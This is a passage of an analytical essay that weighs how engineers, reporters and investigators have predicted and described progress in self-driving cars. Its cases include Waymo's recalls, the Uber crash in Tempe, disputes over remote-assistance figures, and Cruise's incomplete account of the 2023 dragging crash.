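The deadline passed in autumn 2019. Waymo first offered commercial rides without a driver in 2020, in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and in most of America a teenager still can't get around by driverless car. Urmson had also said that it was hard to give a date, so the deadline was closer to a goal than a forecast. A project leader who needs recruits, public goodwill and an employer's money has good reasons to set an ambitious goal.

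The technical parts of Urmson's talk have held up better. In 2013 Google lent its test cars to 100 employees from outside the project and told them to keep watching the road. One of them turned round at 65 mph to get a laptop and charging cable out of a bag. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves, which fits what the operator in Tempe was doing five years later.

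Urmson's other argument against gradually improving driver assistance was numerical. People make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so an assistance system has to step in only that often. A self-driving system makes roughly 1,000 decisions a mile and has to get them all right. He put the difference at eight orders of magnitude. That is too high, because a hundred decisions made during ten seconds behind the same lorry are nearly one decision. Counting each ten-second stretch as one decision still leaves a difference of six orders of magnitude, which is enough to support his argument.

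Urmson also described what a car has to handle in a city, including construction cones, school buses and a police officer's hand signals. Waymo has since recalled its cars over all three. It announced the latest two recalls in November 2026, days after California's freeway ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and the recalls covered all 4,488 of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Urmson had identified the right problems more than a decade earlier, but that didn't help him judge how long they would take to solve.

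### The founder who expected the others to fail

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher co-founded Starsky Robotics, which equipped three trucks to drive themselves and once sent one with nobody in it along nine miles of Florida highway. The company closed in 2020. He published an essay explaining why, and Gizmodo quoted it at length.

He blamed the technology first. Supervised machine learning, he wrote, is "a sophisticated pattern-matching tool", and teaching it a situation gets exponentially more expensive the rarer the situation is. He also blamed investors, who "measured progress on interesting features" and saw little value in the safety engineering Starsky had spent its money on. He expected the remaining companies to lose momentum for two years, followed by a few years of almost no investment. He also seems to have expected that no one else would run an unmanned highway test for five years.

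Seltz-Axmacher was wrong about the field as a whole but fairly close about trucks. Waymo opened its driverless service in Chandler the same year, and in December 2021 a rival, TuSimple, drove an empty truck about 80 miles on Arizona roads, mostly highway. Investment also continued, with Waymo alone raising $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion. But several trucking companies failed, and driverless trucks began regular commercial runs in Texas only in spring 2025. Aurora ran those trucks, and Fridman notes in *Chris Urmson* that Urmson went on to lead the company.

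Gizmodo's reporter found Starsky's founder convincing partly because he no longer had a product to sell. But a founder whose company has failed has another interest, because the failure looks better if nobody could have succeeded. Starsky had also combined self-driving with remote driving, so his essay on the weakness of AI decision-making defended the company's design. Brad Templeton, who had advised the company before it started, treated the reasons for its closure and the prospects of everyone else as separate questions in *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020).

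Seltz-Axmacher had watched an investment round collapse, so his essay's account of it is good evidence that a company with three trucks could not afford to work through the long tail of rare driving situations. Whether anyone knew how to do so is a separate question, which the account does not answer.

### How much work each nine takes

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect demonstration ride around Palo Alto in a Google car in about 2014, and had thought the product was very close. He now calls what followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

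Karpathy did not say what the percentages apply to. If they apply to ten-mile trips, one nine means a failure every 100 miles, and seven nines mean one every 100 million miles, about as far as Americans drive per road death. If they apply to seconds of driving or to junctions, the same number of nines means a different failure rate per mile. The idea explains well why a good demonstration proves little, but nobody can use it to measure a company's progress.

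It also conflicts with Seltz-Axmacher's view of rare situations. Suppose a team has four nines and needs six. If every nine takes equal work, the team has half as much work left as it has already done. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before, the team has about a hundred times as much left.

Test driving supports the more pessimistic version, because a team has to drive ten times as far to see the failures that matter for each additional nine of reliability. But a fleet that has grown tenfold covers that distance in the same time, and a repair that fixes a whole family of situations makes the next nine easier to reach. Both men may have described their own companies correctly, since Starsky had three trucks and Tesla had a very large fleet of customers' cars.

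Karpathy's main forecast was that self-driving is "not even near done". He described Waymo's service as small and uneconomical. Referring to its remote staff, he said the industry had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". He then guessed that Waymo avoids some areas because of poor mobile reception, but immediately admitted that he was making this up and knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. He also said he favoured Tesla's approach and had publicly predicted that it would win.

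Karpathy's remark about the size of the service quickly became outdated. Hubbard reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, though those figures don't show whether the rides make money. But Karpathy's test for whether self-driving was done was that people would no longer need a driving licence, which is nearly the test Urmson chose in 2015. Waymo's cars drive roughly one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive themselves, so by that test Karpathy is still right that self-driving isn't done.

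### Predictions with dates on them

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in artificial intelligence for 50 years, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and marks them every year. The latest marking is by Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He has built and sold robots, but he knows Waymo's cars as a passenger and a neighbour. These are his main predictions about driverless taxis in the United States:

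| Prediction from 2018 | Not before | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Service with fixed pick-up points in one major city | 2021 | Consistent with events |
| Similar service in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo had public riders in ten cities by early 2026 |
| Similar service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in about 15 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within an area of one major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by 2024 |
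| A city clears cars with drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | Not yet due |

Brooks was most clearly wrong about the fourth prediction. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted, but he doesn't count it as a miss because people sometimes help the cars. He argued that Cruise had admitted to using human help and that, without a clear denial from Waymo, one must assume Waymo uses it too.

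The dispute is partly about what "driverless" means. Under the industry's definitions, a car that receives advice is still driving itself, so the service counts as driverless. Brooks answers that in 2018 everyone understood the word to mean no human help, and that the help undermines the economic case for driverless taxis. Both readings are reasonable, but Brooks chose between them after the event, and whether his boldest prediction failed depends on that choice.

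A prediction that something will not happen before a given date is also hard to get wrong. If the whole industry had collapsed in 2019, the predictions in the first four rows would all have come true. Brooks answers this well by comparing himself with the people he was contradicting. He collected 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his marking none had come true. The cautious predictions were far more accurate than the optimistic ones, though Brooks was judging a comparison that included his own.

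In January 2026 he said Waymo was unlikely to reach 50 cities before 2028, since it would have to double from five that year and then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo grew faster and had opened to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It would still have to more than triple in 2027, so his prediction will probably hold, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

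Brooks also describes a failure he saw outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, where a delivery truck was parked with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo car tried to squeeze through, and he walked straight at it until it backed away. It tried twice more, then turned partway round, paused, and drove off uphill. He inferred that a remote assistant had told it where to go. He describes the car's behaviour well, but he could not see whether the software had failed to detect the load, detected it but misjudged the gap, or predicted that the truck would move. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

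Journalists have drawn stronger conclusions from his forecasts than he did. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* used his scorecard to argue that sceptics had felt confounded by the robotaxis but were "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered the cars off the streets. The order applied only to Cruise's cars, and Waymo kept driving in San Francisco throughout.

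### A serving engineer who sees no gaps

Dmitri Dolgov joined Google's self-driving project in 2009 as one of its first engineers and is now co-chief executive of Waymo. None of the other four has had such complete access to a working driverless service. Early in 2026 he told Stripe co-founder John Collison that Waymo had moved past the research stage, and that he saw no limitations or "gaps in the core technology". He said the remaining work was to adapt the cars to new places, prove that they were safe there, and handle winter, which requires heated sensors and better control on slippery roads. He had similarly said in Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025) that the real challenge was building confidence that the cars can cope reliably with any situation.

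Much of what followed supports him. The service spread quickly to new cities, and its reported collisions in California fell from about 10.3 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third. Those figures include any contact, however minor.

Waymo did worse on freeways, which Dolgov had warned Collison were hard because almost nothing happens on them until something severe does. In April its cars began driving into freeway work zones, and two rounds of repairs did not stop them. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the November recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and that Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. The hand-signal recall is awkward for a different reason. In August Waymo had presented police signals as an example of what vision-language models help its cars understand, while noting that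 such models are too slow to control a car in real time.

None of this strictly refutes Dolgov, because "core technology" is such a vague term. Waymo could attribute any failure to missing training or validation, so no failure would ever count as a gap in the technology. The distinction between capability and reliability also does not separate fixable defects from open problems. A car that reads 999 of 1,000 lane closures correctly is plainly capable of reading them, yet nobody may know how to get the last one right. By Brooks's account, Waymo is also considering a stock market flotation at a valuation of around $100 billion, so Dolgov, its co-chief executive, has a strong reason to say the hard part is finished.

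Dolgov is much more convincing about a case he looked into himself. A Waymo car in San Francisco was edging round a bus when it slowed for a pedestrian on the far side. He couldn't understand how the car had detected the pedestrian, since radar doesn't pass through a bus and the cameras caught only reflections and passengers. When he went through the sensor data, he found that lidar pulses had travelled under the bus and returned a faint, noisy signal from the pedestrian's moving feet. That explanation is specific enough for a colleague with the same log to check whether it is right.

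The engineers disagree about whether driver assistance can be developed into self-driving, and each favours his own company's approach. Urmson compared the attempt to practising jumping in the hope of learning to fly, and Dolgov told Collison that driver assistance and self-driving are fundamentally different problems. Karpathy, who spent five years at Tesla working on that approach, thinks it is the more scalable route. All of them may be sincere, since people join companies whose approach they believe in and then see mostly that approach's successes.

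The engineers' agreements are harder to explain by self-interest. Karpathy says demonstrations no longer impress him, and Dolgov, on the other side of the debate, says much the same. Dolgov reports that Waymo's researchers retrained a ready-made vision-language model to drive, and that it drove surprisingly well in ordinary conditions but was still "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs.

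### Whether Uber's car ignored a pedestrian

Reporters rarely make their own forecasts, so it is better to judge them by how they described events that were later documented more fully. The 2018 crash in Tempe is the clearest case.

The first widely quoted explanation came from the local police chief, who told the San Francisco Chronicle within a day or so that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or the software was driving, because the woman had come out of the shadows. His explanation implied that the crash was close to unavoidable in principle. The NTSB later found that an attentive operator would have had a clear view of her.

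Seven weeks after the crash, The Information, a technology news site, published a better account. Citing two people briefed on the matter, it reported that the car's sensors had detected the woman, but its software had decided not to react right away. Uber had tuned the software to disregard objects that pose no danger, such as a plastic bag, and had apparently made it disregard too much. Many outlets shortened this to say that the car saw a pedestrian and ignored her.

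The story was right that the sensors had detected her and that Uber had weakened the car's reactions to avoid false alarms. But the NTSB's final report, 18 months later, described a different mechanism. The software repeatedly mispredicted her path because it discarded her past positions whenever its classification of her changed. It never classified her as harmless. The measure against false alarms was the separate braking delay at the end.

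The difference affects what engineers should repair. If the car had ignored her, they could have made it more sensitive and accepted more needless braking, as with the steam from the manhole. But most of the repair had to be in the prediction software, where part of the problem was still unsolved.

Uber's engineers knew enough to correct the story, but they were not free to do so. The NTSB does not let companies that take part in an investigation release information about it on their own, and that April it removed Tesla from another investigation for doing so. The first official account was the NTSB's preliminary report, which came out about two and a half weeks after The Information's story. The investigators described how the software's classification of the woman had changed, and wrote that emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. They did not explain the discarded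 positions until the final report.

### Two figures for the same remote help

In November 2023, a month after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, The New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, citing two people familiar with the operations. The article also gave a figure of 1.5 workers per car. That figure covered operations staff in general, but a hasty reader could mistake it for the number of remote drivers per car.

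Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that remote staff assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that the newspaper's figure measured how often a car opened a session. He said that in many sessions the car resolved the problem before anyone looked, and that many others were quick requests for confirmation. Cruise soon told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles, which was within the range the newspaper had published.

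One figure is a frequency and the other is a share of time, so both can be true if a typical session lasts about half a minute. If a car averages 12 mph in city traffic, it covers five miles in 25 minutes, and 2% of that is 30 seconds. It covers 2.5 miles in 12.5 minutes, and 4% of that is also 30 seconds.

Each party chose the measure that suited its point. A car that gets help "every few miles" sounds helpless. Help "2% of the time" sounds negligible, although half a minute of advice could prevent a serious mistake. To judge how much of city driving Cruise had left unsolved, an outsider would need to know how often the human's answer changed what the car did, which neither measure shows.

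Waymo's figures present the same difficulty, because a company could truthfully use them to report either no change or a marked deterioration. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. The rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, but the rate per ride rose by about a fifth, from roughly 3.3 to 4 per 100 rides, because the cars drove many more empty miles.

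The rate of about one stop every 200 miles is not comparable with the rate of Cruise's sessions, though it looks at least 40 times lower. A car that sends a question while moving and gets an answer in time may never stop. Brooks wrote that the companies' cars are believed to need help every few miles. If he meant requests of every kind, his claim is consistent with the new figure.

### What Cruise left out

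Within hours of the crash on October 2, 2023, Cruise told reporters that a human driver had hit a woman and launched her in front of its taxi, which had then "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". The statement was accurate, but it left out that the taxi had then moved off again, dragging her underneath.

The employees who drafted the statement may not have known about the dragging yet, but more than 100 people at Cruise knew by the next day, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, the company's law firm. Cruise did not correct the statement, and the video it showed reporters ended when the taxi first stopped. In meetings with city, state and federal officials that day, its staff intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably interrupted the video in some meetings.

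California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the full recording and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV everything on October 3. Most people first heard about the dragging on October 24, when the DMV suspended the company's permits and described it in a public order.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had intended to deceive them. Federal authorities were harsher on Cruise, which paid a penalty to NHTSA and, in November 2024, admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Brooks's verdict that the company was "not entirely forthcoming" seems to understate what Cruise admitted.

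The omission made the crash seem nearly unavoidable, because in Cruise's first version a reckless human driver had thrown a person into the path of a taxi that could do little about it. According to the full version, the taxi also had a fixable defect, and Cruise had other cars on the road running the same software. Reporters who had only the statement and the clip could not have known about the defect.

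### Why company accounts and news stories go wrong

Cruise's case was extreme, but milder pressures of the same kind affect most of what companies publish. Plaintiffs can quote an engineer's frank sentence in court. Calling a fault a "defect" can oblige a company to recall its cars, so its lawyers have reason to prefer a vaguer word. Employees sign confidentiality agreements. Former employees can speak more freely, but the systems they describe may have changed since they left. Karpathy, for example, had left Tesla three years before he spoke to Patel.

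If investors reward features over safety work, as Seltz-Axmacher complained, a company short of money will talk about features and stay quiet about the situations its cars can't handle.

Companies also choose which examples to show. Urmson's talk included a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road, a bird flying across the car's path, and a cyclist running a red light, and the car handled all of them. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) pointed readers to that part of the video and promised more everyday examples each month. Google's first disengagement report, which the law required, unlike the talk, included 13 simulated contacts from roughly the same period.

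Reporters have less reason than engineers to protect a company, but they usually can't see the car's logs. They depend on leaks and on press offices, which choose what to release. A leaker may have a grievance, or may know a number without knowing how the company defines it, as probably happened with the sessions at Cruise. Headlines also have to be short, so "repeatedly mispredicted her path" becomes "ignored her".

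Company engineers can explain a mechanism that nobody outside could have guessed, such as the feet under the bus. They are also believable when they say something that doesn't help them. Karpathy, for example, was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, which was not good publicity for his own work there.

Good reporting reveals what companies would rather not discuss. Cruise gave its own figures for remote help only after the newspaper had published the leaked one. Brooks cites a news story about people who use an app called Honk to earn around $20 for closing a Waymo car door that a passenger left open. A careful reporter can also point out the interest behind a claim. When Thirumalai told Axios that AI offers no shortcut to self-driving, the reporter pointed out that the standards Waymo was recommending would favour a company with Waymo's head start. Digital Journal's *Waymo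 pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) quoted the company's statement that it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations" and gave the reason in the headline.

Hubbard made a prediction and checked it against later data, which Brooks was the only one of the five engineers to do. After Waymo's trips fell in May and June 2026, Hubbard's newsletter suggested that the pause in freeway driving might be the cause, and said to look for a rebound in trips and longer average rides in the next official figures. Both happened. Hubbard then pointed out that freeways had been open for only part of the quarter, so they probably didn't explain all of the increase in ride length.

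Independent investigators can compel people to hand over evidence, which neither a reporter nor a rival engineer can do. They compare a company's data with records from phones, other vehicles and witnesses, and lying to them can be a crime. They also publish enough of the evidence for others to dispute their conclusions. But they are slow and take on few cases. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet would drive about 350 million miles in that time, and its engineers would change the software many times before the findings came out.
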